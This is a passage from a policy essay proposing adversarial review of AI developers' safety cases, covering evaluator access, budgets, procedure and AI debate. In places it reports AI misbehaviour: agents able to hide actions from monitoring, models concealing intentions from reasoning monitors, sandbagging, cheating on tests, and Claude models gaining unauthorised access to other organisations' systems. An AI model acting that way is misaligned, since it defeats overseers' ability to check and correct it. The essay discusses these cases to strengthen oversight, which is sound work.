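Weil concedes that premiums will not reflect extreme losses, and says that an insurer facing such a risk has no more at stake than a paid auditor. An insurer cannot lose more than it has, so damage beyond that point does not add to its losses. Suppose a system has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but an insurer whose policy pays at most $10 billion expects to lose only $10 million, so its premium will reflect about 1% of the expected harm.

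As remedies, Weil suggests requiring insurers to disclose their risk assessments and accept liability for false ones, with public oversight of the risks that premiums miss. All frontier developers could share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as American nuclear operators do, and courts could award punitive damages after near misses. Weil adds that the precautions which reduce ordinary claims, such as better security and containment, also make a catastrophe less likely. This is probably true of escaped agents and stolen models, but it is less convincing for biology, because a developer could cut its claims sharply by fixing everyday chatbot errors without strengthening its pathogen filter.

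An insurer may also side with the developer once something has gone wrong, because both will want to resist claims in court and a published risk case would help the plaintiffs. Mandatory insurance would usefully supplement contested review, particularly if the challenger could demand the insurer's private assessment. But contested review exists mainly for catastrophic risks, which insurers have the least reason to investigate.

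### What outside evaluators get now

The closest existing equivalent to a protected challenger is an outside evaluator who works on a developer's premises under terms the two negotiate privately.

Some evaluators address the financial conflict of interest by refusing payment. METR's policy is not to take payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although companies have given it compute credits and non-public access, according to *Clarifying METR's auditing role*. Evaluators who refuse payment still depend on the developer for access. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind two new laws on AI auditors, told Jefferson Public Radio that evaluators tell her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

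Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) states that evaluators should hold no equity in a company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. It also announces employee-like access for a team from METR. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the team has six people, with company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories that the two sides defined beforehand, and that METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants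 s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the team may not share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

These terms are specific to METR. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, has less access than METR and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) was an early test of the redaction rule. METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR used its right to report the redactions, so readers know that evidence is missing, but they cannot check the conclusions against it.

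OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, and their terms differ a good deal.

| Assessor | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI pre-approves the employees its team can talk to freely |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) | Narrower than the assessment METR had proposed |
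| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's terms. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and lends it devices and workspace. OpenAI approves each member of the team and decides every request for more access. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Transluce can take disputes to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings.

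The blogger thezvi writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo has won a useful limit on redactions. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable. But Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it some other way.

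These terms are still better than those of an earlier pilot. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to study OpenAI's internal monitoring, with no right to disclose what OpenAI redacted from the public summary. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they still found a flaw that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. Limited access can evidently produce valuable findings, though the public learns much less than the developer.

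OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised employee-like access in September, but Transluce says it doesn't have it. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the assessors and chooses which staff they can speak to. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI.) OpenAI answers that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

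### Three dismissals at OpenAI

The limits on talking to staff are more contentious because OpenAI had recently dismissed three safety researchers closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi, the stated reason was that they had shared information inappropriately during an outside safety collaboration.

The three researchers say that the new terms make it easy for OpenAI to hide whatever it wants, and they consider the November agreements a retreat from Altman's promise. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled watching outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access, and asking colleagues why the company was negotiating at all. Thezvi adds that the dismissals, justified or not, could scare other employees out of talking to evaluators.

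The argument for OpenAI's position is that a company needs rules about who can share its secrets. Outside evaluators may work for several developers, and AI companies worry that proprietary information will reach rivals through them. If each employee could decide alone what to share, a well-meant disclosure might expose a security weakness or a training method. OpenAI also says that assessors can get formal statements from it about things they learn informally, so they may still be able to use what an employee tells them.

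Nobody can judge the dismissals fairly without knowing what each researcher shared and what the company's rules allowed at the time. A statute can prevent much of this uncertainty by listing what employees may tell a challenger and giving them a confidential way to do so. If a developer dismisses someone within, say, a year of such a conversation, it should have to prove it had another reason.

### What the statute should guarantee

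The head of a public advocate's office should serve a single fixed term, perhaps six years, because someone hoping for reappointment has a reason to please whoever grants it. A contracted team could be guaranteed a number of contests, such as four over two years, which the regulator would assign at random. The team would then keep its other three assignments even if it argued an aggressive risk case in the first.

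The challenger should be removable only for causes listed in the statute, such as leaking secrets, hiding a conflict of interest or failing to do the work. A court or an inspector general should decide whether one of those causes applies, since the regulator may be the one that wants the challenger removed. This protection is harder to provide under American federal law, because the Supreme Court struck down similar protection for the heads of two federal agencies in 2020 and 2021. A challenger has a better claim to protection than they did because it does not decide anything, but Congress might still prefer to give the job to a private body under a long contract.

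From the day it is appointed, the challenger should have the same access to the developer's systems and records, including internal messages, as the developer's own safety staff. It should also be able to interview employees privately, as METR proposed in October. The developer could object to a member of the challenger's team on grounds of security or conflict of interest, but only within five working days, and the regulator would decide.

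The challenger should publish its risk case without the developer's approval. A third party should rule on redactions, using the review's procedure for secret evidence. The public version should state which conclusions depend on redacted material, as METR's agreement with Anthropic already allows.

Jobs are the hardest conflict to control, because developers can pay far more than a regulator. OpenAI's protocols already provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. A statute could bar members of a challenger's team from taking a job, contract or investment from any developer they have challenged until a year after their last case. If there are only three large developers, a busy team member may soon be barred from all of them, so the levy should pay half the member's salary during that year. The rule should also cover takeovers, because a team that hopes to be bought has a strong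 reason to please developers. Thezvi cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### A budget for eighteen contests

Suppose three developers each have a year like the one described earlier, with two full contests and four short ones, for a total of 18 contests. The figures below are assumptions, but they show what the money would buy.

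| Item | Full contest | Short contest |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, at $2,500 a day each | $1.2 million (eight people for 60 days) | $250,000 (four people for 25 days) |
| Computing | $1.5 million | $450,000 |
| Lawyers and secure workspace | $700,000 | $200,000 |
| A second team to check a sample of the work | $600,000 | $100,000 |
| Total | $4 million | $1 million |

Six full contests and twelve short ones would cost $36 million, or $2 million each on average. If the industry's annual revenue is $100 billion, the $36 million is 0.036% of it.

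A permanent office of 15 people at $400,000 each would add $6 million. Half pay for ten people during their year away from industry would add $2 million, and a fund for awards to outsiders might need $4 million. This would bring the total to $48 million, or 0.048% of revenue. A developer with revenue of $50 billion would pay $24 million a year, and one with $1 billion would pay $480,000.

The number of contests will vary. Five developers with similar years would need 30 contests, costing $60 million, so the fund should hold a reserve of at least $24 million to cover the difference. A developer may also spend far more than $4 million on a single safety case, which would leave the challenger well short of the equal effort called for in the 2024 proposal. If every full contest cost $20 million instead, the 18 contests would cost $132 million, still only about 0.13% of the industry's revenue.

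## Running the exchange from disclosure to hearing

Funding the challenger achieves little if the developer can hand over documents late, answer only the easy objections, or rewrite its safety case halfway through. A contested review needs a fixed order of steps, and each step should produce a document that the judge can check later.

| Step | Who acts | What the step must produce |
|---|---|---|
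| 1. Filing | Developer | A safety case with a defined claim, system and expiry date |
| 2. Threat analysis | Challenger | A dated list of ways the system could cause harm, written before the team reads the safety case |
| 3. Disclosure and access | Developer | Working access, signed answers to a checklist, and a log of every request and refusal |
| 4. Listing defeaters | Challenger | Numbered doubts, each tied to one step of the safety case and graded by severity |
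| 5. Risk case | Challenger | A structured argument that labels each point "not proved" or "dangerous" |
| 6. Reply | Developer | An answer to every admitted objection, and a revised safety case with the changes marked |
| 7. Narrowing | Both sides | A joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute, and which tests could settle it |
| 8. Hearing | Both sides and the judge | A complete record on each remaining issue |

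No regulator appears to have taken an AI system through all eight steps. The best evidence on how to build a risk case comes from an outside review of a Google DeepMind safety case, whose reviewers had very little contact with the company. METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports are more informative about disclosure and replies.

### Filing a claim precise enough to attack

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case in which it claimed that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both stealth on a par with the best humans and situational awareness (a grasp of what it is and what circumstances it is in) to cause such harm. It then used test results to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these abilities. A challenger can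 defeat the argument by showing either that a model could cause severe harm without having both abilities or that the test results don't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one.

Six people reviewed this safety case for *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, published in April 2026. Each worked about one day a week for three months, which came to roughly four person-months in total. They found the safety case unusually explicit and commended DeepMind for publishing its tests, but they struggled to work out exactly what the safety case covered.

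DeepMind gave no threshold for "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it as losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. The safety case applied to "internal deployment", which could mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, with about 185,000 employees. The reviewers could not tell whether "the model" included the tools and long-term memory it might use at work. DeepMind expected the argument to hold for immediate successors within four months, but named no measurable event that would invalidate it sooner. Meanwhile, its engineers would be trying to improve planning and situational awareness, because both make a model more useful.

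It was also unclear whether DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it deployed Gemini or had published it as research. The reviewers judged it by the standard for a deployment decision, which may be stricter than DeepMind intended.

Most of these gaps were visible on a first reading. The reviewers note that with closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing information. A regulator can do the same by checking each filing for completeness before the challenger starts work, and should return any filing that lacks a harm threshold, a diagram of the system with its tools and safeguards, a list of intended users, a hazard list, an expiry date, or the developer's own view of its weakest step.

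### Looking for dangers before reading the safety case

The developer should file its description of the system separately from its safety argument. The challenger can then read the description, list the ways the system could cause harm, and give the regulator a sealed copy of the list before reading the argument. Any danger on the challenger's list but not on the developer's is an obvious place to start looking for defeaters.

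The DeepMind reviewers recommend this kind of independent analysis, although they had already read the safety case when they did theirs. They suggest that each person work alone before the group compares notes. They looked for two kinds of pathway. In the first, a model causes severe harm directly, for example by disrupting Google's services. In the second, today's model weakens the company's defences and a later model exploits the weakness. The weakening need not be deliberate, because staff who rely too heavily on AI may stop checking its work. The reviewers also concluded that ordinary unreliability could cause severe harm without any misalignment, a danger that a safety case about scheming would not cover.

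Reviewers can easily lose track of their early doubts. When the reviewers went back to their first notes at the end of the project, they found several significant points that they had never developed, including that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively. A challenger should number its doubts from the first day and record what happened to each.

### What access adds

The reviewers had two exchanges with DeepMind. The company clarified its main claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end. The reviewers never learned whether DeepMind had a hazard log or a model of the whole system, so they spent part of their four person-months building substitutes.

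METR had much more information when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes access to the unredacted report, a draft critique by Anthropic's internal stress-testing team, and sample data from earlier assessments. METR also asked Anthropic to complete an "assurance checklist" confirming or denying the assumptions its review would depend on. One assumption was that Anthropic knew of no reason the model's test results would be especially misleading.

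The checklist soon proved useful. AI models often write out their reasoning before they answer, and monitors read this text for signs of bad intentions. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave bad intentions out. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on this reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

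METR also wanted to check the company's answers for misrepresentation by interviewing employees who had not seen them. It managed only one interview before publication, and found no substantial inconsistencies. One interview with a volunteer provides little assurance, so the challenger should be able to choose whom it interviews.

Preparing for disclosure can uncover problems too. In July 2026, after searching roughly 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, it found a set that the search had missed, which led it to a fourth incident.

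Private answers can also make a reviewer trust the evidence less. Anthropic told METR that one of its experiments on Claude Opus 4.6 had methodological problems, and that the model was probably worse at carrying out covert side tasks than the published result suggested. This made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in Anthropic's other experiments.

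A challenger also needs to test safeguards as they run, because a developer's description of them may be honest but wrong. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the filters that screen for dangerous requests. Questions about the filters' design might never have exposed such a gap.

### Turning doubts into a risk case

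Two of the DeepMind reviewers listed defeaters by each taking one branch of the argument, questioning every step, and then criticising each other's work. The team marked the results on a diagram of the safety case. A challenger should also grade each defeater. METR's scale would work well: a minor issue is very unlikely to change the conclusion, a significant one makes an important claim uncertain, and a critical one is likely to overturn the conclusion.

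The reviewers' most damaging objection was to the premise that an AI system would have to be as stealthy as the best humans to cause severe harm. DeepMind had argued that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI system under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. It described its evidence as "threat modelling and examples", but the reviewers found only a short paragraph asserting that such oversight had worked in the past.

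They answered by citing two accidents. On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost over $460 million. In each case, a single change got past ordinary controls, without anyone needing to hide it, and reached systems where it could do enormous damage.

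CrowdStrike is the better example, because Knight Capital's loss falls below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold. DeepMind could still reply that its premise concerns deliberate sabotage, or that Google releases changes in stages so that one bad update cannot reach everyone. The reviewers had no way to check either answer. But their examples show that a general comparison with human employees is not enough, and that DeepMind would have to describe the controls it actually uses. If the premise is false, the model might be able to cause severe harm even if all of DeepMind's test results are correct.

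The reviewers also asked how much more likely the test results would be if DeepMind's claim were true than if it were false. Suppose a judge starts out thinking there is an even chance that a model lacks the stealth to do harm. Suppose also that a model without that stealth would fail the tests 95% of the time. If a stealthy model would fail only 20% of the time, a failure raises the judge's confidence that the model lacks stealth to 83%. But if a stealthy model would fail 60% of the time, perhaps because it underperforms on purpose or because the tests leave out tools it would have at work, the judge's confidence rises only to 61%.

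The reviewers graded the real evidence in words rather than numbers, because numerical estimates would have been highly subjective and the tests overlapped. They found "moderate confirmation" that Gemini 2.5 Pro does not reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's own tasks, but only "weak confirmation" that it lacks the stealth that would matter in deployment. They reached the same two verdicts on situational awareness. The two people who did this work said it forced them to examine the evidence carefully, though the grades themselves were not directly useful.

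The reviewers then built three counter-cases against important parts of the safety case.

- **The tests cannot support the claim.** DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), its situational-awareness tests were narrow, and its stealth tests were less independent of one another than their number suggested.
- **Human oversight is a weak foundation.** AI systems work faster than employees, can all make the same mistake at once, and may produce more than people can review. Their overseers get tired, ignore frequent alerts and trust automated systems too readily.
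- **Testing the product is not enough.** Industries such as aviation and nuclear power also require evidence about how an organisation builds and runs its systems.

All three are "not proved" arguments, since none shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro would cause severe harm. The argument about product testing would also apply to almost any safety case that relies on tests of a model. A judge could accept it and still learn little about this release, so it is better addressed to whoever sets the regulator's standards.

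### What a reply changes

Google DeepMind does not appear to have published a reply, so nobody outside the company knows which of these objections it could answer. METR's reviews better show what replies can achieve.

An early version of METR's 2025 review listed 17 minor issues and six significant ones. By publication, Anthropic had revised its report, and METR listed nine minor issues and three significant ones, some of them new. METR still thought that Opus 4 might hide misaligned goals without writing about them in its reasoning, and that it might recognise when it was being tested. But METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage was low.

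METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on Claude Opus 4.6, made two major objections. METR doubted Anthropic's evidence that the model was well behaved, because the model might notice that tests were artificial and had cheated in more than 10% of runs on one set of long programming tasks. METR also thought Anthropic had very little evidence about the upper limit of the model's abilities. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees and reported that none of them believed the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher. Five had originally given other answers and changed them only after Anthropic followed up.

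Anthropic produced a revised report six days after receiving METR's draft. METR then dropped two significant issues and six minor ones. For instance, it no longer objected that Anthropic had considered too few of the ways training can produce misaligned goals. But METR kept both major objections in its review of the revised version, because resolving them required new experiments, not just a better explanation.

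METR learned more about the survey when it reviewed another Anthropic report, on the risk that AI could automate research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) notes that the lowest answer employees could choose was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so sixteen such answers are compatible with a risk of 1% or 49%. Anthropic also disclosed that it had counted one of the five employees as a "no" although that person had never directly answered the question. METR expected Anthropic to correct this. In its earlier review, METR had accepted that all five changed their answers, which is a good argument for giving a challenger the raw responses.

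In both 2026 reviews, METR agreed that the risk was very low, partly because Opus 4.6 had by then been in public use without a major incident. On the research-automation report, METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report. A contest held before release would lack evidence from months of public use, so a challenger might defeat a safety case that would survive the same challenge a few months later.

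METR published reviews of both the original and the revised reports, listed the issues it had removed, and recommended that readers start with the original. A contested review should do the same. If the judge sees only the revised safety case, the developer gets credit for care it took only under pressure. The developer should reply to each objection by conceding it and amending the safety case, answering it with evidence, or explaining why it is wrong. A promise to consider the objection should count as no answer.

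### Which objections the developer must answer

A challenger could also cause delay, by filing two hundred vague objections and demanding an answer to each. American nuclear licensing had a similar problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission later complained that hearings had run months or years late while its licensing boards sifted through poorly defined objections. In 1989 it adopted a stricter rule, under which an opponent of a licence had to do six things for each objection:

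- state the specific issue of law or fact
- briefly explain the basis for it
- show that it falls within the scope of the proceeding
- show that it matters to a finding the commission has to make
- supply the supporting facts or expert opinion, with references
- show a genuine dispute with the applicant, by citing the disputed part of the application or naming the information it should have contained

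Opponents generally could not use a licensing case to challenge the commission's regulations. They could raise a new objection after the deadline only for good cause, such as important information that had not been available before.

The CrowdStrike objection would easily pass this test because it disputes one premise with evidence. The complaint that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging would also pass because it identifies something missing. If DeepMind then supplied a sandbagging test, that objection would lapse, and the challenger would need a new one to argue that the test was poor. The counter-case about product testing would probably fail if the regulator's rules allowed safety cases based on tests alone.

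The rule's main weakness is that opponents had to support their objections before they could see the applicant's internal documents, because disclosure began only after a board had admitted an objection. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1990, but the rule favours opponents who already have experts, as Nevada did in the Yucca Mountain case.

An AI regulator should therefore apply the six conditions after disclosure. A hearing officer who has no part in approving the system could rule on each objection within two days and give a one-sentence reason for every rejection. If the developer hands over a document late, the challenger should have five working days to raise objections based on it.

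### Evidence the public cannot see

Some of the best evidence in a contest will be secret because it could help an attacker or a competitor. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's November 2026 report by arguing that publishing what is speeding up the company's research would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That is a reasonable argument for withholding the details from the public, but not from a challenger bound to secrecy.

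Britain's special advocates show what can go wrong when only part of a team sees the evidence. Parliament created the role in 1997, after the European Court of Human Rights criticised how Britain used secret intelligence in deportation cases. A special advocate is a security-cleared lawyer who sees the secret evidence and represents the excluded person at closed hearings. The main criticism is that, after seeing the evidence, the advocate generally cannot discuss the case with that person without permission. An advocate might read that the person attended a meeting and be unable to ask where they were that day. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled that people under control orders, which restricted terrorism suspects, had to be told enough about the allegations to instruct their advocates effectively.

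A challenger would have the same difficulty if only its lawyers could read the developer's monitoring logs. The lawyers might see a strange pattern of account activity but be unable to ask the team's fraud specialist what it meant. The regulator should clear the specialists to read the logs and give the rest of the team a summary detailed enough to respond to. If a cleared member needs to consult someone else, the hearing officer should decide whether to allow it, and the developer should not see the question.

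The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has a different weakness. It approves surveillance in national security cases and usually hears only from the government. A 2015 law required it to designate a group of outside lawyers and appoint one when a case raises a novel or significant legal question, unless the judge finds that inappropriate. Critics object mainly that the court itself decides when it needs to hear another side, so most applications go unopposed even when they depend on disputed facts. In 2016 and 2017, the court approved four applications to monitor Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's campaign, without appointing an outside lawyer. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. A statute on contested review should therefore make the challenger's appointment automatic and let the challenger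 dispute facts as well as law.

Some evidence may be too sensitive even for a cleared challenger. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule for scientific papers that would also work here. Authors should publish their evidence if it is safe to do so, and otherwise show it to confidential reviewers. If they can do neither, they may describe the evidence as background but cannot use it to claim that a model is below a danger threshold. In a contest, the developer could not rely on any evidence that it refused to show the challenger. This could occasionally exclude a sound test, but it would give the developer a strong reason to find a safe way to share the evidence, such as letting one cleared microbiologist read the results at the developer's offices.

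The rule would also address assurances that outsiders cannot test. Anthropic told US congressman Greg Casar that its production safeguards would have prevented the three incidents it reported in July. Casar (2026) replied that nobody outside the company could evaluate this claim while Anthropic withheld the logs.

The developer should have three working days to propose redactions for the published risk case and explain each one. The hearing officer can then apply the four questions METR asked about Anthropic's redactions: how much they cover, whether the stated reasons are sound, whether the redactions strike a fair balance with the public's interest, and whether they affect any point in dispute. The public version should mark every cut where it occurs.

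### Narrowing the dispute and hearing it

English civil courts often direct opposing experts to meet and write a joint statement of what they agree on, what they dispute and why. A contested review should require this before its hearing.

In the pathogen example, the two sides disagreed about whether attackers who rotate accounts escape the developer's monitors. They could agree in advance to accept the result of a test with 200 simulated attacks that rotate accounts. If the monitors catch only 120, or 60%, then 2.4 of the six attempts a day that pass the filter will succeed. That is nearly 880 a year, compared with the developer's estimate of about 110. The judge can use the test result to settle the dispute about the monitors, but still has to decide whether that many successful attempts is acceptable.

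Suppose the challenger files 30 objections and the hearing officer rejects eight. The developer concedes six of the remaining 22 and amends its safety case. It answers another nine well enough that the challenger withdraws them. Joint tests settle two more, which leaves five for the hearing. At two hours each, they would take two days.

At the hearing, the people who ran the tests should answer the questions, since a lawyer or executive may not know why an engineer discarded a result. Australian courts sometimes have opposing experts give evidence together, so that the judge can put the same question to each and let them question one another. This suits technical disputes because an opposing expert can challenge a vague answer immediately. The judge can close the session while the experts discuss secret evidence, then reopen it and summarise the point for the public.

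### An eight-week timetable

A full contest of 40 working days could run as follows.

| Working days | What happens | Due at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The regulator checks the filing, and the challenger studies only the system description | Accepted filing; sealed threat analysis |
| 4–8 | The challenger reads the safety case, and the developer provides access and completes the checklist | Signed checklist; disclosure log |
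| 9–16 | The challenger runs tests and interviews staff | List of defeaters |
| 17–20 | The challenger writes its argument | Risk case |
| 21–22 | The hearing officer applies the six conditions | List of admitted objections |
| 23–30 | The developer responds | Reply; marked-up safety case |
| 31–36 | The two sides meet and run joint tests | Joint statement |
| 37–38 | Hearing | Transcript |
| 39–40 | The judge deliberates | Decision, with full reasons to follow |

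METR's experience suggests this is tight. The dates below come from its reviews and its list of publications. For the August 2026 report, the count starts on the day Anthropic published it.

| What METR reviewed | Start | Published | Calendar days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4 and 4.1 | 20 August 2025 | 28 October 2025 | 69 |
| Sabotage risk, Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March 2026 | 29 |
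| Automated research, February 2026 report | 6 March 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 63 |
| Misalignment, August 2026 report | 14 August 2026 | 20 October 2026 | 67 |
| Automated research, August 2026 report | 14 August 2026 | 5 November 2026 | 83 |

Only one of these five reviews took eight weeks (56 calendar days) or less, and none included a hearing. METR was not working to a regulator's deadline, so a funded team could probably go faster, but the timetable would still fail at several predictable points.

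The challenger would have at most 17 working days with the system before its risk case is due, fewer than the minimum of 20 in SecureBio's standard. The budget pays each specialist for 60 days and the contest lasts only 40, so the team can spend the other 20 testing a near-final version before the developer files. The developer would then have to list any later changes so that the challenger knows which tests to repeat.

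Late disclosure is the next weak point. If the monitoring logs arrive on day 15 instead of day 8, pausing the clock adds seven days and the contest finishes on day 47. The developer could also include a new experiment in its reply on day 30, leaving the challenger only six working days to examine it. The hearing officer should then add five days, or exclude the experiment if the developer could have run it before filing.

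Some evidence takes too long to gather in an eight-week process. A trial of whether novices can grow a pathogen with a model's help, for example, may take months. The developer should start such a trial before it files and let the challenger comment on the design. If the results aren't ready by the hearing, the judge could allow only verified researchers to ask the model biology questions until the results arrive.

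The system may also be out of date before the contest ends. METR's May 2026 review covered Opus 4.6 and less capable models, so it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released in April. Likewise, thezvi (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the August report covered events only up to 15 July, so METR's last review of it appeared almost four months after the period it described. This is another reason to limit an approval to one version.

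If each of the eight steps has a 90% chance of finishing on time, and delays are independent, the whole contest has only a 43% chance of doing so. A regulator should therefore aim for eight weeks but allow ten before the deadline becomes final. If the developer causes a delay beyond that, the system should stay unreleased until the developer delivers what it owes. If the challenger causes the delay, the judge should decide on the record as it stands.

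## Using AI systems as advocates

In the eight-week timetable, the challenger has 17 working days to study the safety case, test the system and write a risk case. AI systems can read logs and draft objections far faster than people can, so both sides will want their help. The regulator must decide how much of the argument AI systems may handle.

A human challenger can use AI to search records, run tests and suggest defeaters, while people decide what to argue. One side can instead have an AI advocate write its case and defend it against human opponents. In an AI debate, AI systems argue both sides and a person usually decides which side won.

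| Arrangement | Who chooses the arguments | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | The human challenger | Busy staff accept weak or invented objections |
| AI advocate on one side | An AI system, for that side only | The judge follows the more fluent side |
| AI debate | Two AI systems | Both systems miss the same flaw |

Most of the research concerns AI debate, which began as a way to train AI systems rather than to license them.

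### A trial between two AI systems

People can train an AI system by rewarding its good answers, but only if they can tell which answers are good. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) suggested how people might judge answers they could not have worked out themselves. In the simplest version, two AI systems see the same question and each gives an answer. They take turns making statements, and then a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. One system's win is the other's loss, and training rewards winning. A trained system can answer questions without a debate.

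The arrangement resembles a trial. Jurors can decide a technical case they could not have investigated themselves, because each side's lawyers have a reason to expose the other's mistakes. But a court also has witnesses, physical evidence and penalties for lying, while the judge in the basic debate game has only what the two systems write.

The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A system that lies has to defend every step of a false argument, while its opponent has to refute only one. If that is right, neither system can do better than to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

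A debate can also reduce a large question to a small one. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical debate between two AI systems over a complex change to a company's software. They eventually disagree only about which version of a software library the company runs, which the judge can look up without understanding the rest of the change.

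### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 on debates between people in front of human judges. They found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate, and they had no fix for this "obfuscated-arguments problem".

Suppose an AI advocate defends a safety case in 2,000 small steps, one of which is false, and the challenger has time to check 100 of them. The challenger has a 5% chance of reaching the false step. It may have good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, but the judge learns little from being told that there is an error somewhere, because a challenger could say the same about a sound argument.

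One remedy is to make the advocate write out every step in a form that people can check. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that an argument written this way can be far too long for an AI system to produce, even if the version another AI system could check is short.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose giving the two systems different jobs. The prover breaks its conclusion into smaller claims. The estimator states how likely each claim is to be true, and does not have to find the flaw. The prover must then pick a probability it considers wrong, say whether it is too high or too low, and defend that claim by breaking it down further. If the prover cannot show that any of the probabilities is unreasonable, the estimator wins. The prover gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that nobody can find it, because it then cannot prove a low probability wrong.

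Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can beat a dishonest prover on average, using about as much computing as the prover. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities do not overturn the conclusion.

If an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold, and each has a 99.9% chance of being right, the conclusion has about a 90% chance of being right. If each step has a 99% chance, the conclusion has only a 37% chance. A judge can hardly tell 99.9% from 99% by reading, so the protocol rejects arguments like this even when they are true. That suits a regulator that puts the burden of proof on the developer, though it will sometimes block a safe system.

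Three of the co-authors found and fixed an error in the original proof's definition of stability, and the corrected version dates from July 2026. The theorem describes idealised players, so real models may not behave as it predicts.

### One claim argued in two rounds

The pathogen filter can show how this would work in a review. The developer claims that its monitors catch 95% of the people who get past the filter. Its AI advocate, acting as the prover, supports this with four smaller claims:

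- the simulated attackers in its tests behaved like real ones
- the monitor links accounts that one person controls
- staff suspend a flagged account within an hour
- the logs record every conversation

The challenger's AI system reads the same records and gives these claims probabilities of 80%, 30%, 90% and 95%. If these figures stand, the developer loses the point. The developer's advocate therefore argues that 30% is too low and cites a design document specifying that the monitor links any accounts that share a device.

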